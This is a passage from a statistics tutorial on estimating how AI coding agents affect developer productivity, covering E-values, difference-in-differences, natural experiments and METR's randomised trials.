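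Whether an E-value of 1.79 is reassuring depends on what else affects descriptions and merging. In the invented table, established contributors are 4.5 times as common among pull requests with long descriptions, and their short-description pull requests are 1.72 times as likely to be merged as newcomers'. A confounder that strong could create a risk ratio of up to 1.48, more than enough to explain the risk ratio of 1.24. The estimate is also imprecise because the table has only 100 long descriptions from newcomers. Its 95% confidence interval goes down to about 1.04, which has an E-value of only 1.24.

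Odds ratios can make a result look much more robust than it is, because most pull requests get merged. Suppose the merge rates are 90% and 80%:

| Ratio put into the formula | Value | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio for merging | 1.125 | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio for merging | 2.25 | 3.93 |
| Square root of the odds ratio | 1.50 | 2.37 |

*Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of the odds ratio when at least 15% of cases have the outcome. This helps, but the result is still too high here because merging is so common. It is better to convert the model's predictions into probabilities and take their ratio. Even then, the E-value depends on whether the analyst counts merging or not merging as the outcome. The risk of not merging is 20% in one group and 10% in the other, a ratio of 2, which gives an E-value of 3.41. A paper should say which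 outcome it used.

Researchers who report an E-value still need to think about actual confounders, and VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers sometimes misuse it. But papers that don't report an E-value often don't discuss unmeasured confounding at all. This was true of 52 of the 69 papers in a sample that VanderWeele and Mathur cite.

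### Testing adjustment against experiments

The most direct test of adjustment is to compare an adjusted observational estimate with the result of a randomised trial of the same treatment. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with an American job-training programme for people who had great difficulty finding work. According to the trial, training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from two national surveys and adjusted for measured differences between these men and the trainees. The trainees had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while the men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. The adjusted estimates varied widely, and many wrongly suggested that training greatly reduced earnings.

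Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied in 1999 that better methods could recover the effect. They used only the trainees whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794. They discarded surveyed men who did not resemble the trainees, matched the rest on propensity scores, and got estimates close to that figure. But Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later found that such methods did not recover the trial's result in LaLonde's original sample.

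Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data with modern methods, including double machine learning. With the first survey, the unadjusted gap was −$8,497, but the adjusted estimates were all positive and several were near $1,794. With the second survey, the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When they kept only comparable cases from the second survey, the adjusted estimates were all negative, while the trial's estimate for those cases was $306. The adjusted estimates were too imprecise to rule out agreement with the trial.

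They also ran a placebo test, estimating the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect was zero, but every method that used survey data found a large negative effect, even with the first survey. So the methods that came close to $1,794 may have done so partly by luck, and a researcher without the trial would have had good reason to distrust them.

Placebo tests can also support an adjusted estimate. In Imbens and Xu's study of lottery winners, which had data on six years of earlier earnings, these tests strongly supported the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. An analyst studying coding agents could test whether adoption appears to affect developers' output in the months before they adopted one.

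Advertising is closer to AI tools in one respect, because who gets the treatment depends on detailed predictions of success. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) studied 15 randomised trials on Facebook. To imitate an observational study, they set aside the control groups and compared people who saw an advert with eligible people who did not. They measured lift, the percentage by which an advert raised the rate of an outcome such as a purchase.

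In one trial, the advert raised purchases by 73%. The unadjusted comparison gave 316%, and several methods that adjusted for the full set of covariates gave between 74% and 100%. In another trial, the estimated increase was 2.4%, but the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. That advert had reached only 6.6% of the eligible people, and the authors suspect that Facebook had picked out those most likely to buy. For half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the adjusted estimates were consistently off by more than a factor of three.

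*Close Enough?* repeated the exercise with 663 trials, more than 5,000 features of each user, and deep-learning models. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity-score strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

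Double machine learning did better than stratification but still overestimated the typical effect by about three to five times. The researchers think the main problem is the data rather than the models. Facebook chooses adverts through auctions, and advertising platforms don't usually keep all the information that determines who wins.

GitHub's records have a similar gap, because they rarely show how the developer judged the task before choosing an agent. The size of the errors at Facebook can't be assumed to apply to coding agents, and developers may select tasks less precisely than an advertising system selects users. But a large dataset and a flexible model don't by themselves make an adjusted estimate trustworthy. The survey of social scientists and its companion trial may eventually provide a direct comparison for AI tools.

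## Estimating effects from the timing of adoption

An analyst can't adjust for how careful a developer is, because GitHub doesn't record it, but can compare her work from before and after she had an agent. This comparison removes the effect of any constant difference between developers, measured or not. Other things that change over time can still affect it.

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 AIDev repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but they changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity, so Awan attributes this to wider changes in software development. Without that comparison, the results would have suggested that people check less carefully once a machine does the work. The one large difference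 between the groups was that adopters' pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. Their testing also improved somewhat.

### Comparing two changes

Awan's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. Here are invented figures for the average length of a description, in words:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
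| Adopters | 100 | 180 | +80 |
| Non-adopters | 80 | 95 | +15 |
| Difference | 20 | 85 | **+65** |

Comparing adopters before and after adoption would give an effect of 80 words, and comparing adopters with non-adopters only after adoption would give 85. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the non-adopters' increase from the adopters' increase, which gives 80 − 15 = 65 words. If review comments fell from 4 to 3 per pull request among adopters and from 5 to 4 among non-adopters, the estimated effect on comments would be zero because both groups fell by the same amount.

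To see what this estimates, add and subtract the change that adopters would have had without the agent:

difference-in-differences = effect on adopters + (adopters' change without the agent − non-adopters' change)

The parallel-trends assumption is that the bracket equals zero. In the table, this means adopters' descriptions would have grown from 100 to 115 words without the agent. The two groups can start at different levels. For example, adopters can be more careful than other developers, as long as this doesn't make their descriptions grow faster.

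Whether trends are parallel can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Suppose adopters make 50 commits a month and non-adopters make 10, and both groups' commits would grow by 20% without any tool. Adopters would gain 10 commits a month and non-adopters 2, so the estimated effect would be 8 commits even if the tool did nothing. Comparing changes in the logarithm of commits, which reflect percentage changes, would correctly give zero. But if both groups would have gained 2 commits without the tool, using logarithms would give the wrong answer.

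Awan's conclusion about reviewing would not hold if the control developers were also using AI. Many AI tools leave no trace in a repository, so AI may have caused some of the change that both groups share, and subtracting that change would hide the effect. Awan also concludes from the longer descriptions that developers are documenting more, but an agent may have written the extra text.

### When adoption and new work start together

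The main threat to parallel trends in this field is that people often adopt a tool when they start new work. Their activity would then have risen even without the tool, and researchers can't estimate that rise from non-adopters who started nothing new.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They also counted commits in four projects that had some history before adopting the agent OpenHands. The total rose from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 in the five months after, or 4.98 times as many:

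| Months from adoption | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 2 | 2 | 44 | 5 | 32 | 66 | 387 | 171 | 148 | 39 | 7 |

Two of the four projects had no commits in this period until the month before adoption. In the fifth month after adoption, all four together made 7 commits, down from an earlier average of 25 a month. This looks like a burst of work that began around the time the agent arrived and then ended. The agent may have made the burst larger, but a controlled estimate of that effect would need similar projects that began a burst without an agent. Khosravani and Mockus give no such estimate and say the before-and-after figures are not effect sizes.

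Difference-in-differences has to leave out projects that use an agent from the start, because they have no "before" period. Such projects are common. Khosravani and Mockus checked the dates of 28 other OpenHands projects and found that 19 had adopted the agent within 30 days of being created. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) also reports a higher share of AI-assisted commits in new projects than in the older ones the same team had studied. Estimates from established projects may therefore be of little use for judging effects in the projects where developers use agents most.

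Starting a new project can also confound studies of individual developers. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, studied 5,346 developers and dated adoption by the first commit that named Claude Code as a co-author. In the month of adoption, the number of programming languages a developer used rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. But someone who decides to write an application in Rust may install Claude Code because she doesn't know Rust. In that case, the project led her both to adopt the agent and to use a new language.

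When Quispe and Xu dropped every commit that Claude had co-authored, about two-thirds of the rise remained, so they were not just counting the agent's own output. A new project could produce the same result, because the developer would also use its languages in the commits she wrote herself. Quispe and Xu accept that no check of this kind can settle whether adoption caused the rise, and they call their estimates associations.

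### Event studies and staggered adoption

An event-study plot shows the estimated difference between adopters and controls for each month before and after adoption, usually with confidence intervals. If the estimates before adoption are all close to zero, the two groups were moving together, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to move together without adoption. If adopters were already pulling ahead, the trends were probably not parallel.

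A pre-trend test checks these earlier months, so it can't detect new work that begins in the month of adoption. The plot would be flat before adoption and then jump, as it would if the tool had caused the change. The test can also miss a real difference in trends when the data are noisy.

A further complication is that projects adopt at different times. Many older studies handled this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which gives each project and each month its own constant and estimates a single coefficient for having adopted. The following invented projects would all make 10 commits every month without the tool. The tool adds 2 commits in the first month of use and 6 in the second:

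| Project | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Late adopter | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Never adopts | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The average effect over the three months of use is (2 + 6 + 2) / 3, or about 3.3 commits, but the regression gives 2. Its estimate is too low because it partly uses the early adopter as a control for the late one. Between months 2 and 3, the late adopter gains 2 commits while the early adopter gains 4, so the tool appears to reduce the late adopter's commits by 2. If we removed the project that never adopts, the regression would give an effect of zero, even though the tool increased commits in both remaining projects.

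The economist Kirill Borusyak and colleagues developed an estimator that avoids this error in two steps. The analyst first fits the project and month constants using only the observations without the tool, which in the table are the six cells containing 10. She then uses those constants to predict what each adopter would have done without the tool, and subtracts the prediction from what happened. Here every prediction is 10, so the differences are 2, 6 and 2, and their average is the correct 3.3. Grouping the differences by time since adoption gives the points for an event-study plot, which are 2 in the month of adoption and 6 a month later. The method still assumes parallel trends, so if new work caused the jump, the analyst would estimate its size correctly but wrongly attribute it to the tool.

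### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor or an agent

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used this estimator to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It matched them on monthly activity over the previous six months, so that growing projects would be compared with other growing projects.

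In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, the estimates were:

| Outcome | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | 4.4 |
| Lines added | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| Warnings from automated code analysis | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

All the outcomes passed the pre-trend tests. He et al. conclude that Cursor brings a temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. But we would also expect a temporary gain if teams added the configuration file when they began a large new feature. Matching on past activity can't rule this out, because records of past activity don't show what a team was planning to build.

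The rise in complexity is harder to interpret. Code written during a burst of new work stays in the project, so complexity would remain high after the burst ended. He and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for the number of lines of code each month. But adopting Cursor can add lines, so the adjustment may also remove part of Cursor's effect on complexity. The estimate is therefore closer to the extra complexity for a project of a given size than to the total increase.

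The configuration file is also only a rough sign of use. It may be there because one contributor tried Cursor once, and developers in the control projects may have used other AI tools without leaving a trace. The study therefore estimates the effect of visibly adopting Cursor, compared with the usual mix of tools at the time.

Agarwal and colleagues used the same method to estimate that commits rose 36% in projects new to AI and 3% in the others. They had 401 adopters and 606 controls for the first estimate, but 117 adopters and only 73 controls for the second. In projects new to AI, commits more than doubled in the month of adoption. New work could explain part of that jump as well.

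The rule for choosing adopters may have raised the estimate. Each adopting project needed at least ten agentic pull requests, which excluded projects that tried an agent and then became inactive, while control projects could become inactive and remain in the sample. Selecting adopters by what happened after adoption would make agents appear to raise activity even if they had no effect. Because the rule applied to both groups of adopters, it doesn't obviously explain the difference between 36% and 3%.

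In the event study, code complexity in the projects with earlier AI tools was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agentic pull request. Agarwal and colleagues don't consider this a clear violation of parallel trends, but they call such differences concerning. The estimated 43% rise in complexity for these projects may therefore include an increase that began before they adopted the agent.

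*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) used the same estimator to compare adopters whose AI configuration files were more developed with those whose files were less developed. According to the paper, some projects may have written these files only after adopting an agent. Developers may write more detailed instructions if agents already work well in their project, so better results among projects with detailed files wouldn't show that the files helped.

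### Finding controls without the tool

Hidden AI use can bias estimates even at a company that logs its tools. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), 113 developers had never adopted an AI tool according to usage logs, yet 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request that the company had labelled as created by AI. If a third of the controls adopt a tool at the same time as the adopters and gain just as much, a true gain of 3 pull requests will appear as a gain of 2. The team checked for this bias by moving the 36 developers into the adopter group and re-estimating the effect.

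In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each adopter with a similar developer exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. To try to account for new work, they required the control to have opened a pull request on the matching date, so that both developers were in an active period.

They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

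| Outcome | Output as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the versions made available to users, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the extra code, fit it into the project and decide what to release. In their model, code and human effort are poor substitutes. Suppose a 1% increase in code would, by itself, raise output at the next stage by 0.5%. At the degree of substitution they estimate, even an unlimited supply of code could raise that output by at most 26%.

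These estimates are too high if adopting an agent predicts a busy period better than opening a pull request does. To test this, Demirer and colleagues estimated the "effect" of two products without AI: a paid GitHub subscription and Dockerfiles, which describe how to package software. Both effects were very small. The Dockerfile test compared adopters in 2025 with controls in 2024, so it is also evidence against a large general rise in activity between those years. But people who adopt an agent may have more ambitious plans than people who adopt Dockerfiles. For autocomplete, the estimated gain in commits was about 36%, compared with a productivity gain of roughly 26% in earlier field trials.

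The percentages are also averages over individual developers. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, although combined output rises by only 11%. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports a far smaller increase for the United States, where it estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions and raises quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

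Part of the decline in effect size from commits to releases may arise because the two estimates cover different developers. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had made a release before adopting. For the agent Codex, this left 3,033 developers, compared with 41,139 for commits. Effects were generally larger for less active developers, and those who already publish releases may be more active than most. The bottleneck explanation would be better supported if the same decline appeared when only developers with earlier releases were included in both estimates.

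Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar gap inside companies. Their data cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events, including code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the project-tracking system Jira. They estimated effects using differences in when firms adopted AI tools. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the increase in completed tasks was small and not statistically significant, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

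Reviewing seems to be one reason. After agents arrived, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. Among Awan's open-source developers, however, reviews became quicker and lighter, both with and without agents. Whether reviewing becomes a bottleneck may therefore depend on how strictly an organisation requires it.

Chen and Stratton argue that a firm's adoption date depends largely on how long its security checks, legal approval and small pilots take, and that this is plausibly unrelated to its growth. The argument fails if firms hurry through these steps when they are about to expand or launch a product, or if they reorganise their engineering teams around the time of adoption. Tasks might also have become larger, in which case a constant number of completed tasks would hide a real gain. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning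 to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a related method to study Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. It compared engineers who used either tool between 5 and 11 January with engineers who never used them. It modeled how the two groups' output had moved together before the rollout, then used the non-adopters' later output to predict what the adopters' output would have been without the tools. Adopters merged more pull requests than predicted, and the gain lasted. But an engineer who tried an agent that week because a project was starting could also have merged more than predicted, even if the tool had no effect.

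### When something outside the user's control changes access

In most of these studies, someone chose when to adopt the tool. Natural experiments avoid this by using an outside event that changes who can use it.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to suspend access to it. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used the older Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% before the suspension to about 1% during it, then rose to 27% afterwards. Starting a new project might explain why one developer tried the model on a particular day, but it would not explain why nearly the whole group stopped using it at the same time.

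Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). This is the effect of access, which can differ from the effect of use because developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for everything. Instrumental variables can also be used to estimate the effect of use. An instrument is something that changes whether people use a treatment, is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through that use. Here the instrument is whether Fable 5 was available.

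Compared with the suspension, use was 81 points higher before it and 26 points higher after it, an average of about 54 points. If access affected merging only through use, then:

effect of use = effect of access / change in use = 1.4 / 0.54 ≈ 2.6 points

Hua's own estimate is 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 8.0. It applies only to work for which access determined whether the developer used Fable 5, so it doesn't cover pull requests that the developer would have given to another model anyway.

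The calculation would fail if the suspension affected merging in some other way. Losing a model interrupts people's work and may change the speed and usage limits they face, as Hua acknowledges. The outcome is also a weak measure of a model's quality. About 93% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were merged within a week even before the model's release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the same person who opened them. Fable 5 might write noticeably better code without changing these numbers. Because most users switched to Opus 4.8, the estimate compares two capable models and doesn't measure the effect of working without AI.

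Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 was a natural experiment on access to AI. Hua reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky compared GitHub developers in Italy with those in other European countries and found no change in the overall output of experienced developers. Being in Italy during the ban can serve as an instrument for using ChatGPT, provided nothing else changed Italian developers' output in those weeks.

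Some people may have avoided the ban with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The ban would then have reduced ChatGPT use by less than it seems, and its effect on output would understate the effect of losing ChatGPT. Dividing the change in output by the change in use corrects for this, but the result is unreliable when the change in use is small. If the ban had cut use by only 5 percentage points, a chance difference of 1% in output would become an estimated effect of 20%.

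Some analysts use past values as instruments when no outside event is available. He et al. used earlier complexity as an instrument for current complexity to test whether growing complexity slows a project down later, and found that more complex code led to fewer new lines. The method assumes that earlier complexity is unrelated to anything else that affects the project now. That assumption would fail if, for example, an experienced maintainer gradually lost interest, which may both make the code messier and slow the work.

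A regression discontinuity design compares people just above and just below a cut-off set by a rule. GitHub has offered its assistant Copilot free to maintainers of popular open-source projects. Suppose eligibility required a popularity score of at least 1,000. Maintainers with scores of 995 and 1,005 should be similar, so a sudden jump in output at 1,000 would be evidence that free access had an effect. If maintainers just above the line made 21 commits a month and those just below it made 20, the effect of eligibility would be one commit a month. If eligibility also raised the share using Copilot from 35% to 60%, dividing the effect of eligibility by this increase, as before, would give the effect of using Copilot, 1 / 0.25 = 4 commits a month.

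This comparison would be unreliable if maintainers could raise their own scores above the cut-off, since the most eager would then cluster just above it. It would also be unreliable if the same score brought other benefits, such as funding or publicity. The result would apply only to maintainers near the cut-off, who already run popular projects and may gain more or less from Copilot than a newcomer would.

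## Randomised trials of AI tools

Researchers who run a trial assign use of the tool at random, but they must first choose whether to randomise by task, developer or team. That choice affects how precise the estimate is and which of the tool's effects it includes.

### Tasks, developers or teams

Randomising tasks is the most precise option when there are few participants, because everyone works under both conditions. Suppose 16 developers do 15 tasks each. The developers' average times have a standard deviation of one hour, and the times for each developer's tasks have a standard deviation of two hours. If AI has the same effect on everyone, randomising the 240 tasks gives an estimate with a standard error of about 15 minutes. If eight developers use AI for everything and the other eight never use it, the standard error is about 34 minutes, because one unusually fast developer shifts the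 average of the whole group.

When a trial randomly assigns each developer's tasks to be done with or without AI, the effects of one task can carry over to the next. Suppose AI saves 20 minutes on a task but leaves behind code that adds 10 minutes to the developer's next task. About half the tasks in each condition follow a task done with AI, so the extra time is the same in both, and the researchers find a saving of 20 minutes, even though a developer who used AI for everything would save only 10 minutes a task.

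Randomising developers brings the later downsides into the comparison, but developers also affect their colleagues. For example, everyone in a team of ten might normally complete 10 tasks a month. Five of them get an agent and complete 12 each, while the other five complete only 9 each because they have to review the extra code. The gap between the groups is 3 tasks per person, or 33%, but the team's total output has risen only 5%, from 100 tasks to 105. This effect on colleagues is called spillover. It can also make the gap understate the agent's effect, if agent users share what they produce and their colleagues gain too.

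Randomising whole teams keeps most spillover inside the groups that the researchers compare. It costs precision, because members of a team tend to have similar output and each one adds less new information. With teams of m people, and a correlation of ρ between the outputs of two teammates, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If teams have six developers and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.2, randomising 1,200 developers by team gives the same statistical precision as randomising 600 individually.

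### METR's trial of early 2025

METR randomised tasks in its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. It paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on projects they already knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

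Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and requested features, and split up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on that issue. If they could, they could choose any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. If they could not, they had to avoid all generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, and they reported the time they spent before and after code review.

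The list of tasks existed before random assignment, so AI could not change which tasks the researchers compared. Trials that count commits or pull requests lack this protection because a developer can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted a regression of this form, where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise:

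log(time) = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × log(forecast time without AI)

The logarithm turns b₁ into a percentage change, e^b₁ − 1, and stops a few very long tasks from dominating the result. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI allowed were somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts. Adjusting for the forecasts is safe because the developers made them before the coin flip, so AI can't have affected them.

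The slowdown was unexpected. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, machine-learning experts by 38%, and the developers themselves by 24%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had made them faster.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the projects, large and complex code, unreliable AI output, and the AI's lack of unwritten project knowledge. They warn that these analyses are speculative. For instance, the slowdown was greater on tasks that developers said they were experts at. Randomisation allows a fair comparison of work with and without AI within both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but the trial didn't randomise familiarity itself. Familiar tasks may differ in other ways that make AI less useful.

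Unfamiliarity with the tools may not explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it had a similar slowdown, and developers showed no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The developers also knew which condition they were in, and several said that taking part had led them to use AI when it wasn't productive. But the slowdown was similar among those who reported using AI as they normally would.

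A more difficult objection is that developers may have done more within each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, and some of the extra time could have gone into better tests or documentation. However, the developers who said that AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others. This evidence relies on self-reports, so it doesn't fully answer the objection.

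The sample was also small, and 16 people on mature projects can't represent software development in general. The reanalysis in *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates the results other researchers might get if they repeated the trial elsewhere. If AI's effects varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, 95% of the results would fall between a 55% cut in time and a 193% increase. Most of that range comes from the assumed variation between settings, but it is still a reason not to treat the 19% figure as a constant. The figure is also dated, because current agents are several generations ahead of the tools in the trial.

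### The second trial and its missing tasks

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, again randomising tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
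|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The same people may well have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up as AI improved, but the first two rows are not enough to show this. Six of the original developers are missing from the second row, the tasks were different, and both intervals from the second trial include zero. METR itself judged the new data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

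Some of the problems arose before randomisation. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

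When developers withhold tasks, the comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on each of 60 tasks and 60% on each of another 40, and she submits only the 60. Random assignment still splits those 60 fairly, and 10% is the right estimate for them. But her average saving per task across all 100 is 30% (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60). Similarly, because some people declined to take part, the result can be accurate for the participants without representing everyone else.

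Other problems arose after the coin flip, and these do bias the comparison itself. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Losing outcomes after assignment in this way is called attrition. Imagine ten tasks in each condition, of which seven would take 2 hours by hand and three would take 10, and suppose AI halves the time for all of them:

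| | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks finished | 4.4 hours | 2.2 hours | −50% |
| Long tasks abandoned if AI is not allowed | 2.0 hours | 2.2 hours | +10% |

The tool halves the time for every task, yet it appears to slow people down because the longest tasks are missing only from the group done without it. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would help if they could tell beforehand which tasks would be long, but it would not help with tasks that they abandoned after finding them harder than expected.

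Time also became difficult to record. A developer might start an agent, spend 50 minutes on something unrelated, and then take 10 minutes to check the result. If she reports an hour, she includes time spent on other work, but if she reports 10 minutes, she leaves out the time lost switching between tasks. This error mainly affects the tasks done with AI, so it doesn't cancel out when the two conditions are compared. Some developers also said the quality of the finished work differed between the conditions, in which case the times don't measure equivalent work.

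METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true productivity gain for these developers. This holds only if AI helps more than average on the tasks developers withheld. The evidence is that developers expected it to, but similar expectations were badly wrong in the first trial. Developers might still be right about which tasks gain most, even if they overestimate the gain on all of them. METR's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because developers didn't submit the tasks needed to test it.

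### Getting around the refusal to work without AI

The simplest of METR's six proposals is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. More people would accept a week without AI than several months, and fewer would abandon tasks. But a short trial leaves little time for slow effects to appear, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

A second proposal is to randomise developers instead of tasks. Each developer would then have AI for all of their tasks or none, so they could not keep AI-friendly tasks out of the randomisation. But METR expects even more people to refuse to take part if they might have to give up AI completely, and the estimates would be less precise. METR also plans to use observational data, which can include people who would never join a trial but bring back the problem that people choose whether to use AI and for which tasks.

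Questionnaires can also reach people who refuse to work without AI, but METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of the gains that technical workers reported in its survey. Tests of what agents can do by themselves need no human participants, but they only measure capability. An agent that can complete a task alone may still save a developer little time if she has to check everything it did.

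The most promising way to measure speed is to give everyone the same task, so that participants can't choose tasks that suit the AI or hold back those that don't. An early example is *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a trial in which programmers had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot were about 56% faster. Becker and colleagues object that such a task is unlike most software work and probably resembles much of the model's training data.

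In November 2026 METR piloted a version that doesn't require anyone to work without AI, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour performance of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4). This design should make recruitment much easier, but it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, and a result from one optimisation task may not apply to other work.

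A fixed task also lets researchers measure outcomes other than speed. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 mostly junior developers had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a programming library that none of them knew. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant that could produce the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The p-value of 0.01 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 4 to 30 points for the 17-point gap.

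If that loss of understanding lasts, it would carry over from one task to the next, and a trial that randomises tasks would miss it. A developer who learned less from an AI-assisted task on Monday would be slower on Tuesday whether or not she was assigned AI that day. Anthropic gave the quiz straight after the work, so it could not tell whether the gap persists.

Anthropic also sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Four participants who delegated everything to the AI averaged 39%, while two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. Anthropic did not assign these ways of working, so the two who asked questions may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with. Anthropic accepts that this part of the analysis shows no causal link. Yet the study's one-sentence summary says that AI lowered scores "except when used for explanations rather than delegation".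 This wording makes an association among a couple of dozen people sound like a result of the trial.

### Offering access to people who don't have it

Researchers can offer an AI tool to a random half of the people who don't yet use it, instead of asking current users to stop. Recruitment is easier because no one has to give anything up. The difficulty is non-compliance, since some people will ignore the offer and some who don't receive one will get the tool elsewhere.

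The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone assigned to be offered the tool and everyone assigned to the control group, whether or not they used it. It keeps the benefit of randomisation because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. Comparing only the people who used the tool with the control group would bring back self-selection, since the most eager people are the most likely to take up an offer.

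Researchers who want the effect of use can estimate it for compliers, the people who would use the tool if offered it and not otherwise. Some people would use it in either group and some in neither, and if the offer matters only through use, it changes nothing for them. Assume also that nobody would use the tool only when they weren't offered it. Then:

intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × average effect on compliers

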